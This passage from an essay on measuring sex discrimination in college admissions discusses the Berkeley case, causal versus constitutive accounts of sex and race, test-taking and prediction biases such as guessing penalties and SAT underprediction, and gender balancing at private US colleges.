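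Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another possible hidden cause. If only exceptionally skilled women applied to engineering, and the department admitted them at the same rate as men of ordinary skill, it would be holding women to a higher standard. Conversely, a department that admits fewer women may have had weaker female applicants that year.

Most researchers who cite the Berkeley case assume that department choice and admission have no unrecorded common cause. Bhadane and colleagues consider this unrealistic and built a test that allows for such causes. The test still assumes that no unrecorded cause also influences the applicant's sex.

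The reasoning starts from the supposition that sex has no direct effect. In that case, whether Department C would admit a particular person does not depend on their sex, and the share of people it would admit is the same among men as among women. Every man who applied to C and got in is someone C would admit. Every woman who applied to C and didn't get in is someone C would reject. Since C cannot both admit and reject the same kind of person, the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%:

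P(applied to C and admitted | men) + P(applied to C and rejected | women) ≤ 1

The same must be true with the sexes swapped, and for every other department. If any of these sums exceeds 1, sex must have a direct effect. Suppose that 90% of men and 90% of women apply to the same department, which admits 80% of the men and 30% of the women. The sum is 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, so no hidden cause of this kind could explain the gap.

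For Department C at Berkeley, the sum is only about 0.26. Bhadane and colleagues used the data on the six largest departments to draw a million sets of plausible underlying rates, and every set passed the test. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from these data, because models with and without a direct effect both fit the figures.

This is a fair correction to the confident conclusion of 1975, but it reveals little about Berkeley, because the data would have passed the test whatever the admission decisions were. The sum for a department can exceed 1 only if the shares of men and of women who applied there add up to more than 1. Department C has the highest total, 0.44, from 12% of the men and 32% of the women. The data would have passed even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. In principle, every man might have applied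 to a department that would also have admitted him if he were a woman, and every woman to one that would also have rejected her if she were a man. This is not believable, but the test can't rule it out because it allows hidden causes of any strength.

Bhadane and colleagues also applied the test to 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which gave its highest distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Here the gap remains between men and women in the same field, so the usual analysis finds unfairness. The new test again gives "undecidable", because distinctions are so rare that failing it would have required more than 93% of one sex to be in a single field.

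The test is therefore useful for guarding against hasty conclusions, but it is poor at detecting discrimination when applicants are spread over many departments. Learning more would require data on the suspected causes, such as test scores or home states. The mathematics works for any two groups, but someone has to suggest which causes to record.

### Questions outside the formula

Even with perfect data, the direct effect leaves out everything that happens through the choice of department. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a pay gap between men and women that disappears once researchers take performance reviews into account. The company may feel vindicated, but somebody should still ask why the reviews differ by gender. The chapter describes the moral justification for such adjusted comparisons as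 weak. (Some philosophers go further and argue that the choice of department is part of what sex means in a society, so that the two effects cannot be separated at all.)

The number of places in each department also affects the gap. In the two-department example, suppose the second department doubles its places, which raises its admission rate from 20% to 40%. The college then admits 480 + 80 = 560 men and 120 + 320 = 440 women. The gap falls from 24 percentage points to 12, although the applications are the same and each department still admits men and women at equal rates.

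The college could even close the gap without creating any new places. It now gives 600 places to the first department and 200 to the second. If it gave each department 400, both would admit 40% of their applicants, so 40% of men and 40% of women would get in. The direct effect is zero before and after each of these changes, so a college that looked only at the direct effect would have no reason to consider them. How a college divides its places is therefore a question of fairness too. There may be good reasons for an unequal division, such as a shortage of engineers or the cost of teaching, but the college needs to weigh them against the effect on women.

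Bickel and colleagues found that Berkeley departments that required less mathematics tended to be harder to get into. They suggest this was partly because people without the mathematics for other subjects applied to these departments instead, and partly because students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left less room for new ones each year. They were unsure why these students took longer, but the possibilities they mention include poorer job prospects and less pressure on women to complete their studies. The university could not control some of these causes, but it had some influence over how long its degrees took.

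Comparing admission rates can reveal a gap, and comparing them within departments can help locate it. Lenders and Oloo would also ask about women's schooling and choice of subject, but the admissions records do not cover what happened before people applied.

Bickel and colleagues had reached similar questions by 1975. They wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, and recommended that the university press schools to prepare girls and boys equally. Their calculation ruled out one simple explanation and led them to look at an earlier stage, a real achievement for a generic method. But their figures began with the application form, so the claim about socialisation rests on other knowledge about women's education, including research then under way at Berkeley on preparation in mathematics.

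The question about places, by contrast, would arise for any group concentrated in crowded departments. It suggests expanding the departments women already choose, whereas asking why women avoid science suggests encouraging them to apply to science departments.

Knowledge of the group matters more when the department may have influenced who applied. A department with a reputation for treating women badly may receive few applications from them. If it admits those few at the same rate as men, the direct effect of gender on admission is zero. Women made up 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, which could reflect their schooling, their interests or the department's reputation. The admission rate would look the same in each case.

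## Whether sex can be separated from its social effects

To measure the direct effect of sex on admission, one has to imagine changing an applicant's sex while leaving in place everything that usually goes with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a conceptual mistake, because much of what goes with sex is part of what sex is. This is the paper that Lenders and Oloo cite in their call for more group-specific research. The argument has four steps:

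1. A causal model can separate direct from indirect effects only if it is modular, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay as they are.
2. A modular model treats sex as a trait that would keep its meaning even if its links to career aims and choice of department disappeared.
3. Those links are partly constitutive of sex as a social status, which means that they help to make it what it is.
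4. Cutting the links would therefore change what sex is, and the "direct effect" of sex on its own misdescribes what discrimination acts on.

### What a causal model takes for granted

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have in mind the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. Pearl's simplest diagram of the Berkeley case, which links sex, department and admission, corresponds to two equations:

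department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and the modeller assumes modularity, meaning that one equation can be changed without changing the other. For example, the modeller can replace the first equation with "everyone applies to mathematics" and compare the admission rates for forms marked "male" and "female". The difference is the controlled direct effect of sex in the mathematics department. The natural direct effect, which leaves people's choices of department as they are, also depends on modularity.

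Most defenders of causal models accept this much. The controversy is over what modularity implies about sex. If the mechanisms are separate, somebody could stop sex from influencing career aims and choice of department without changing how admissions committees react to a woman's application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call the trait in such a model "sex-on-its-own", and they deny that it is what worries people about sex discrimination.

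### Catholics and earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the point with religion, where it is easier to see. Suppose a modeller draws arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection of Christ, belief in the Pope's infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. Modularity implies that every Catholic could give up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue without changing what "Catholic" means or what effects it has. This is hard to believe. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that Catholicism partly consists of these beliefs and practices, so being Catholic does not cause them.

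A cause comes before its effect, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. A constitutive relation holds at a single moment. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded together, are a water molecule. If a chemist removes one of the hydrogen atoms, a hydroxide ion remains, and calculations that still treat it as water would be mistaken.

Individual exceptions do not refute the claim, because it is about the category. Somebody who rejects the Pope and has not attended Mass since the age of six may still be a Catholic, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that one could tell an employer about such a person and record the reaction. But the category "Catholic" gets its meaning from the Church, not from any one member.

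Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in a similar way. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, boys more often grow up thinking of mathematics as a suitable career, and people who make admission decisions associate the subject with men. Pearl would treat these facts as effects of sex, whereas Hu and Kohler-Hausmann treat them as part of what it means, in this society, to be a man or a woman.

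To show why this matters for discrimination, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. In a society that steered people with attached earlobes towards the humanities and away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a serious social wrong, and earlobes might need legal protection. The steering makes the difference, and a causal model would call it an indirect effect of earlobes. If a modeller could remove every indirect effect of sex, the remaining direct effect would resemble the officer's dislike of attached earlobes.

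This explains well why sex discrimination is worse than an arbitrary preference, but it is a weaker argument against measuring a direct effect. If a researcher changes "female" to "male" on one application, other women still avoid mathematics, and both words keep their present meanings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relationships in a society, not what happens to one application. Their reply is stronger against the natural indirect effect, because committees might well see women differently if women chose departments as men do.

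The third step is also open to dispute. Years of mostly male applicants may cause committees to associate mathematics with men, and an ordinary causal model could then include that association as another variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of their view of social categories is beyond their paper's scope, and they do not explain how to tell a constituent of sex from an effect of it.

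They want researchers to keep using diagrams. They admire Pearl for making people state their assumptions about how the world works, and they propose constitutive diagrams, which would show what a category consists of. They don't draw one for sex, but judging by their examples, it might connect "woman" to the shortage of female applicants in mathematics, the careers that girls learn to consider and the association of mathematics with men, with lines that mean "is part of" instead of "causes". It would help to answer how the social meaning of being a woman would change if women applied to mathematics as often as men, whereas a causal diagram helps to answer how many women would be admitted if one link changed.

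Such a diagram would not be enough to determine what is unfair. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had already argued that calling an act discriminatory both describes it and judges it, so a causal relationship alone cannot establish discrimination. Establishing it also requires an account of the social meanings that make up the category and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly, given those meanings.

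### Studying perceptions instead

Doubts about whether sex and race can be causes are older than this argument. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes a school of statisticians who hold that only things one could in principle manipulate have well-defined effects, which rules out race and gender. Two well-known proposals to address this problem, from 2011 and 2016, now also serve as replies to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Most of the debate has been about race, but participants generally mean their conclusions to cover sex too.

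The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effects of perceived race. An experimenter cannot change a job applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had done this in an audit study by varying the names on CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In a similar study of sex in college admissions, the cause would be the committee's belief that an applicant is a woman.

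Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that perceived race cannot replace race throughout a model. An employer's current beliefs about an applicant do not explain why earlier discrimination left that applicant with fewer qualifications. This objection limits the proposal but does not defeat it, since a researcher studying only the employer's decision can ignore the earlier stages.

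Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make the more fundamental objection that people do not perceive somebody's race separately from everything else about them. They imagine an anthropologist, Ursula, in a society that believes in witches. Ursula shows people a woman who waves a small stick and moves her lips. If the woman has warts and a pointed hat, the audience sees a witch casting a spell. If she has neither, they see somebody waving a branch and talking to herself. The audience sees a different act in each case, even though Ursula has held the movements constant.

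They apply this to prosecutors who read files on two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Giving both files the same location removes one difference but may create another, because a prosecutor may expect to find a Black person there and be surprised to find a white one. A clean record may also seem more remarkable in someone the prosecutor thinks the police are more likely to arrest.

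Psychological research gives this some support. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite a finding that people are more likely to regard a push as violent if they think the person pushing is Black, and another that people are more likely to see someone in high-status clothes as white. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, which uses records on 330,000 workers in Brazil, finds that employers are 10 percentage points more likely to perceive university graduates as white than other workers with the same skin tone. In that setting, a model that treated education only as an effect of race would have left out education's effect on how employers perceive race.

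These findings show that race and other features affect how people perceive each other. They also fit a causal account in which education changes how employers classify workers, so they do not show that the relationship is constitutive. Either account would be a problem for an experimenter who assumes that a name changes only one belief.

In 2024, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann left more room for experiments than their earlier conclusion suggested. They say that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided, but that researchers must state what they think race is and which differences in treatment they consider unjust. One study found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were alike, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this shows little discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat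 identical records identically. Someone who thinks heavier policing makes a Black person's arrests weaker evidence of wrongdoing might expect a fair prosecutor to charge Black people less often than white people with the same record.

### Bundles and signals

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, begin with the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "No causation without manipulation" and ask whether anybody could assign race at random. They respond by dividing race into elements, such as a name or a neighbourhood, some of which an experimenter can vary. This approach accepts that race is a social category and still allows experiments.

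Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one part of the bundle may change the bundle as a whole. If researchers sent a city's employers enough fictitious applications from men called Jamal, employers might change their minds about how common the name is among Black people, which would change what the name means. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) answer that an ordinary audit study is too small for this to matter, although a sweeping policy change might be large enough.

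Weinberger also argues that if a name is just one part of race, experimenters have no clear reason to choose names so carefully. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because people in a survey did not recognise them as such. They needed names from which employers would infer the applicant's race. Weinberger therefore treats names as signals, in a causal chain from the category to the signal to the outcome. The experimenter changes the signal to what it would have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group.

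This does not require race to be a biological trait. Weinberger borrows an example that Kohler-Hausmann used to argue against causal tests. In an imagined society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Being a Royal is a social status that consists of much more than a cape, but a researcher could still dress a commoner in one and see whether people step aside. The test would show that people treat Royals differently, though not why the society has Royals or whether it should. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, but a dealer could change its label and see what happens to the price.

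Researchers can also learn from signals without changing them one at a time. One study of traffic stops compared the racial mix of drivers stopped by day with that of drivers stopped after dark, assuming that officers could not see who was driving at night. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger admits that the method sometimes fails. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, with the original words and gestures. Many audience members disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the real one, partly because he smiled so much. Clinton's gender may still have counted against her, since people may judge a man's smile differently from a woman's. To correct for this, the director would have to change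 the smile, and then perhaps the voice, the posture and the jokes. Weinberger concludes that once the list of changes has no clear end, the question of gender's effect no longer has a clear causal meaning.

Sex is probably harder to separate from the rest of the content in an application form than in a CV, and easier than in a debate. Changing the name at the top is easy, but the applicant's essay, hobbies and references may also reveal their sex or seem different because of it.

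Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger's solution avoids the hardest part of the problem. It treats names, universities and social position as signals of race, so race itself consists only of appearance and ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from a richer idea of race, and anyone who holds that idea will not accept a solution that assumes it is false.

### Red, crimson and race

Mossé and colleagues keep both the richer idea and the causal model by putting a category and its constituents in separate models. They begin with a bird that has learned to peck at red objects and pecks at a crimson one. It seems right to say either that the bird pecked because the object was crimson or that it pecked because the object was red. But "red" and "crimson" don't belong in the same causal model, because nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson.

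The detailed model therefore contains only pecking and four shades (crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise), and the simple model contains only pecking, red and blue. An alignment is a rule for translating the detailed model into the simple one. Here it translates crimson and scarlet as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue.

The alignment is causally consistent if making a change and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the change. Suppose somebody repaints the crimson object cyan. In the detailed model, the bird stops pecking. In the simple model, the object changes from red to blue, and the bird also stops pecking. If this works for every pair of shades, "red" is a legitimate cause of pecking. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the alignment would fail, because red would have no single effect.

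Similarly, a detailed model could include a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position, and the alignment would map combinations of these to a race. Changing somebody's race always means changing some of its constituents, just as changing a colour always means changing a shade. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them. Mossé and colleagues argue that this removes the supposed conflict between causal models and the view that society constructs race.

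Mossé and colleagues concede, however, that somebody still has to decide which features belong to race, and that different changes to those features may have different effects. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV changes the applicant's most likely race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, but employers may react differently to the two changes. Researchers must then decide how to combine the effects and how much inconsistency to tolerate. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment for race would be even roughly consistent across settings.

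The two-department college in the Berkeley discussion shows how serious this problem could be for sex. One department admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, and both ignore whether a form says "male" or "female". If choice of department partly constitutes sex, then sex would have no single effect on admission at this college, because changing the word on the form has no effect but changing the department can alter an applicant's chances by 40 percentage points. In the same way, "red" has no single effect on a bird that pecks only at crimson. The framework permits a causal model of sex, but a model that counted department choice as part of sex might be a poor one.

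Mossé and colleagues also use their framework to interpret constitutive explanation. In their example, Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different rules about childhood. Similarly, one can ask whether a woman would be admitted if she were a man, or whether she would be admitted if people did not think of mathematics as a subject for men. The question about social norms is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want constitutive diagrams to address. Mossé and colleagues argue that both questions are causal, and they do not choose between them as definitions of discrimination. Admissions records are much better suited to answering the question about the individual applicant.

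### What to hold equal

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that many people on both sides wrongly assume that an effect of race must be measured with everything else held equal. Leavitt holds that people assign race by actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. A researcher can therefore compare Black and white people who are alike in other respects, or let those respects differ as they do in society. Both comparisons are causal, because both concern how the same decision-maker would respond to two different people.

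For example, suppose a prosecutor charges 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, regardless of race. With everything else equal, race has no effect. But if 80% of the Black people and 20% of the white people were arrested in Brownsville, the prosecutor charges 56% of the Black people and 44% of the white people. Leavitt calls this 12-point difference a within-race effect.

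The choice of which effect to measure can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates according to the within-race effect, but had no such preference with everything else equal.

This is a strong reply to the claim that causal methods can study only sex on its own, but it leaves open which effect amounts to discrimination. The prosecutor in the example ignores race, so whether the 12 points are unfair depends on whether it is right to treat the two neighbourhoods differently.

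In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court faced a choice of this kind after an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority reasoned that the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men, so firing him was sex discrimination. The dissenters replied that the employer would also have fired a woman who was attracted to women. More data on the employer's decisions would not have settled the disagreement, which, as Mossé and colleagues point out, was about whether to hold sexual orientation constant when changing sex.

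There are also good reasons to keep some causal test. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause. Weinberger argues on practical grounds that a law against discrimination has to distinguish an employer who rejects somebody because of race from one who does so out of personal dislike. Even with the moral theory that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann demand, it would still be necessary to find out why the employer rejected the person.

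### What this means for group-specific research

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that sex cannot be separated from its social effects is itself quite generic, since they also apply it to race, Catholicism and an imaginary society obsessed with earlobes. They do not compare group-specific with generic research, and they give no example of either kind finding a harm or remedy that the other missed. If they are right, a method that treats sex as an isolated trait rests on a mistake about what sex is, but that would not by itself show that the method gives worse results in practice.

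Their view does imply that researchers need to know about particular groups. A researcher can't learn what constitutes being a woman by studying what constitutes being Catholic, so each constitutive diagram would require its own research. But without a way to tell constituents from effects, errors in that research would be hard to correct. For example, two experts on gender could draw different diagrams from the same facts about schools and careers.

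Lenders and Oloo draw a more modest lesson, that researchers should ask why fewer women apply to science departments. Someone who rejects constitutive relations can ask that too. In a causal diagram, the question is about the arrow from sex to department, and a more detailed diagram by Pearl already includes career aims as an influence on the choice of department. A causal modeller can add schooling and parents' expectations, estimate how much each contributes, and call the indirect effect unfair. On the constitutive argument, however, separating out the direct effect is not the right way to decide whether the college discriminated.

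The best support for group-specific knowledge is that both sides, including people who accept sex as a cause, need it to design a test. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to find out which names employers associate with Black applicants. Repeating the debate experiment properly requires knowing how audiences react to a smiling man, and studying an alignment or a within-race effect requires knowing which features go with which group. Some of these facts take years of research on a group to discover, while others, such as those about names, take only a short survey.

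## How gender shapes college admissions

Even before a college reads an application, gender can influence which subject a pupil applies for, how they answer the questions on an entrance test, and how well their scores predict their later grades. Some colleges then deliberately consider gender when choosing students. An auditor who compares only overall admission rates, the starting point at Berkeley, sees the combined result of these effects. The auditor could also test for narrower effects at each stage.

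### Choosing a subject

Girls who are good at mathematics are often even better at reading, which may partly explain why fewer women apply for mathematical subjects. *Math and language gender stereotypes* summarises a large international study of 15-year-olds, in which this relative strength in reading largely explained why fewer girls planned mathematical careers. It also describes a study that followed pupils from the last year of school and found that those with high ability in both mathematics and language were less likely to go into science and technology than those who were strong in mathematics but only moderately good at language. The pupils with high ability in both were more often girls.

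The gap between boys' and girls' plans to study mathematics is wider among pupils who are better at it, according to *Gender differences in the intention to study math increase with math performance*. Pupils' relative strength in mathematics compared with reading doesn't fully explain this gap. If it did, the gap should narrow among the best mathematicians, because boys and girls in that group differ less in relative strength.

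Confidence may also matter. *Peers, parents, and self-perceptions* (2025) compares pupils' ratings of their own mathematical ability with their actual ability. Girls rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations lower than equally able boys. Between twin brothers and sisters, who share a home and parents, the gap was 0.45. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means the average girl rates herself below about two-thirds of equally able boys. Adjusting for the girls' better English reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.28 in the whole sample and 0.43 among the twins.

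This is hard to reconcile with the international study, in which the difference between mathematics and reading performance fully accounted for girls' lower opinion of their mathematics ability. The twin comparison is the stronger design because it rules out differences between families. But it measures only what pupils believe about themselves, and a girl who underrates her mathematics ability might still apply to study the subject.

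If an admissions algorithm gives credit for how confidently applicants write about their chosen subject, the confidence gap could lower women's scores. An auditor could test for this by comparing the algorithm's scores for men and women with the same mathematics results. If the women's scores are lower, the auditor could then remove the personal statement to see whether the difference disappears.

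One objection is that some of these differences reflect free choice. A woman who excels at both mathematics and literature has good reason to study literature if she prefers it, and a college that admits her to that course has not wronged her. On this view, it would be strange to aim for equal numbers of women and men in every department.

Some evidence suggests that preference isn't the only influence. BestColleges' *STEM Gender Gap Narrower at Schools With High Math SAT Test Scores* reports a study of physics, engineering and computer science students by Joseph Cimpian, a professor of economics and education policy at New York University. At US colleges whose students have high SAT mathematics scores, the ratio of men to women in these subjects had fallen to 1.5 to 1 by 2022. At colleges with average scores around 450, it rose from 3.5 to 1 in 2002 to 7.1 to 1 in 2022, so women's share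 fell from 22% to 12%. A fixed difference in what men and women enjoy would not by itself produce opposite trends at different colleges. However, the trends could diverge without anybody's preferences changing if more of the women who wanted to be engineers went to high-scoring colleges.

Researchers could better separate choice from constraint by changing one possible constraint and seeing whether applications change. For example, schools could tell a random half of their pupils how they compare with the rest of their year in mathematics. If the informed girls then applied for engineering more often than the uninformed girls, mistaken beliefs had been holding some girls back. If there was no difference, girls might prefer other subjects, or something else, such as a department's reputation, might be putting them off. Researchers could test for that by changing how the department teaches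 or recruits. These experiments would not settle the moral question of whether a preference that a girl acquired from her upbringing counts as free.

### Sitting the test

Men still score slightly higher than women on the SAT overall, although women in the class of 2025 averaged 522 in reading and writing, 2 points more than men, according to WIA Report's *Men Still Hold an Edge on Women on the SAT* (2025). A gap in average scores may reflect what people know, but it may also depend on how the test treats people who are unsure of an answer.

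Many multiple-choice tests deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Suppose each question has five options, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, because 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. But a candidate who can rule out three of the options has an even chance of being right, so guessing gains 1/2 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8 of a point on average. A candidate who leaves eight such questions blank therefore scores an average of three points lower than an equally knowledgeable candidate who guesses.

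Women appear to leave more test questions blank than men. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, people answered practice questions from SAT history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but when there was one, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, even though they knew as much and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

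Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied what happened when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Women had been skipping many more questions than men, and the reform reduced that gap. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. High-performing candidates are the most likely to have their admission to a selective programme decided by a few points.

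The reform is a general remedy for a problem that research on one group helped to identify. The new rule applied to everyone, so Chile did not have to treat women differently or even identify them. Men who disliked guessing presumably benefited as well.

Penalties for wrong answers may matter less elsewhere. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna used data from the Turkish university entrance exam to model how candidates decide whether to answer. They found that women were significantly more averse to risk but that this had only a small effect on scores. They think penalties are worth keeping because they make a test more accurate by reducing the role of luck. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, which also used Turkish data, found that women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the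 gap was larger in mathematics and reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk would not explain the reversal, so an auditor should compare skipped questions by subject.

The pressure of a competitive exam might also affect scores. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* compares opposite-sex twins in Chile who took both the university entrance exam and a national school test that had no consequences for them. Boys were ahead in mathematics on both, but their lead was larger on the entrance exam, especially among high performers. Comparing twins removes differences between households, but the two tests differ in more than pressure. Pupils take the school test in tenth grade at the latest, so the gap may have grown for other reasons before the entrance exam. The paper also notes that examiners may give pupils extra time on the school test.

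### Predicting grades

If test scores understate what women can do, women should get better grades at college than their scores predict, and they do. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, a study for the College Board, which runs the test, used records on 223,858 students at 171 US colleges. They predicted each student's average grade in the first year with an equation fitted to all students together. They then subtracted the predicted grade from the actual one. A positive figure means that a group did better than predicted:

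| | SAT alone | School grades alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Black students | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic students | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Asian students | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| White students | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The figures are in grade points on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 and a B is worth 3. Marini and colleagues consider errors of this size minor, and they are minor for an individual student. But a selective college ranks thousands of applicants close together, so a small error that is always in the same direction could change who gets in.

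The SAT underpredicts women's grades and overpredicts Black students' grades. Suppose it predicts an average grade of 3.00 for a group of women and for a group of Black students. On these figures, the women will average 3.12 and the Black students 2.87. A developer who assumes that tests underrate disadvantaged groups might add 0.12 to both predictions. This would correct the prediction for women but make the one for Black students 0.25 too high instead of 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 from both would correct the prediction for Black students but make the one for women 0.25 too low.

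Changing the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. If a college dropped the SAT and used only school grades, the error for women would fall from 0.09 to 0.06, but the error for Black students would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. A researcher who studied only women might recommend dropping the test without noticing the larger error for Black students.

A generic method could correct predictions for both women and Black students by applying the same rule to each group: measure the group's average error and add it to the group's predictions. But Black women belong to both groups, and Marini and colleagues report errors by sex and by race, not by the two together. If 60% of the Black students were women, and the gap between women and men were the same among them as in the whole sample, the SAT would overpredict Black women's grades by only about 0.02 and Black men's by about 0.30. Subtracting 0.13,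 the average overprediction for Black students, from every Black applicant's prediction would therefore make the predictions for Black women about 0.11 too low.

It is also unclear whether a college should make these corrections at all, and a US college is not allowed to make them by race. Marini and colleagues list several possible causes of the errors, including the quality of early schooling, how well students adjust to college, and differences in how strictly courses grade. If women choose more courses with generous grading, some of the 0.12 reflects grading rather than ability. An auditor could check this by comparing men and women with the same scores who took the same course. A penalty for wrong answers cannot explain the women's figures, because the SAT dropped its penalty in 2016. If Black students get lower grades because a college supports them badly, lowering their predicted grades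 would make the forecast more accurate but penalise them for the college's failure.

The SAT has since gone digital. College Board's research list, *SAT Validity*, includes several newer studies, and a pilot found that the digital test predicts college performance as well as the paper one did. But none of the studies' descriptions mentions over- or underprediction by sex, so the 2019 figures still appear to be the latest of their kind.

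In Chile, where a national system assigns applicants to programmes largely by test score, researchers have moved from measuring prediction errors to studying how those errors affect admission. A chapter in Reyes Hinrichsen's *Exploring Education Policies and their Socioeconomic Implications* (2023), written with three colleagues, compares women and men who were barely admitted to their programmes, much as economists compare the last man and the last woman hired. The women earned higher first-year grades and were more likely to graduate on time.

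Everyone faces the same cutoff in this system, so the bias comes from what the score measures. If women with 600 points did as well at university as men with 620, a cutoff of 600 would in effect hold women to a standard 20 points higher. Reyes Hinrichsen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the men who enrolled would have been rejected under the standard women effectively faced.

They also simulated two remedies. Adding points to women's scores would have given about 2% of female applicants a place they preferred to the one they got. Reducing the weight of test scores for all applicants had an effect of similar size. By this measure, the tailored remedy had no clear advantage over the general one, although a simulation cannot show how applicants would respond to a new rule.

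### Deciding whom to admit

Some US colleges favour men because more women apply and the colleges want a balanced class, not because of predicted grades. Suppose 20,000 women and 10,000 men apply for 1,500 places, and the college gives half of the places to each group. It then admits 3.75% of the women and 7.5% of the men. Whether this satisfies "parity" depends on whether one compares the numbers of men and women admitted or their chances of admission.

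Brown University resembles this example. It received roughly twice as many applications from women as from men and admitted men at a higher rate to balance the class, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Anti-DEI Push Reshapes Higher Education, With Unintended Consequences*, which draws on a December 2025 *Washington Post* report. Wonkette, a partisan blog, gives the rates as 7% for men and 4.4% for women.

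Kelchen (2025), in *A Look at Admissions Rates by Gender*, found that Chicago and Swarthmore, like Brown, admitted men at a higher rate than women, while Caltech, MIT and UCLA admitted women at a higher rate. UCLA is a public university, and the law forbids it to consider applicants' sex. As at Berkeley, its gap may come from which courses men and women apply for.

Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges, so these colleges have more freedom than public ones to consider an applicant's sex. *Examining the Private Undergraduate Admission Exemption to Title IX's Prohibition* (Creps, 2026) describes how private colleges lobbied for the exemption because they feared that admitting more women would lower academic standards, upset alumni and deter donors. Women now apply in greater numbers than men and do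 better at college, so the exemption may help men with weaker records get in.

The motive today is partly commercial. Madeleine Rhyneer, who ran admissions at four private institutions, explains in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Attacks on DEI May Hurt Men in College Admission* that colleges fear they will be harder to market if their campuses become too female. Athletics may be another motive. A college can comply with Title IX in athletics by giving women a share of team places that matches their share of the students. Creps found in earlier research that colleges with too few female athletes were more likely to admit men at higher rates. Limiting the number of female students may be cheaper than starting new women's teams. It would be hard to guess the athletics motive from a general theory of discrimination.

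Creps worked in admissions for nearly ten years at two highly selective private colleges and saw how the balancing worked. The committee first chose applicants on their academic and other achievements. It then waitlisted or rejected many of the women it had chosen and gave their places to men it had previously waitlisted or rejected. Admissions staff call this "shaping".

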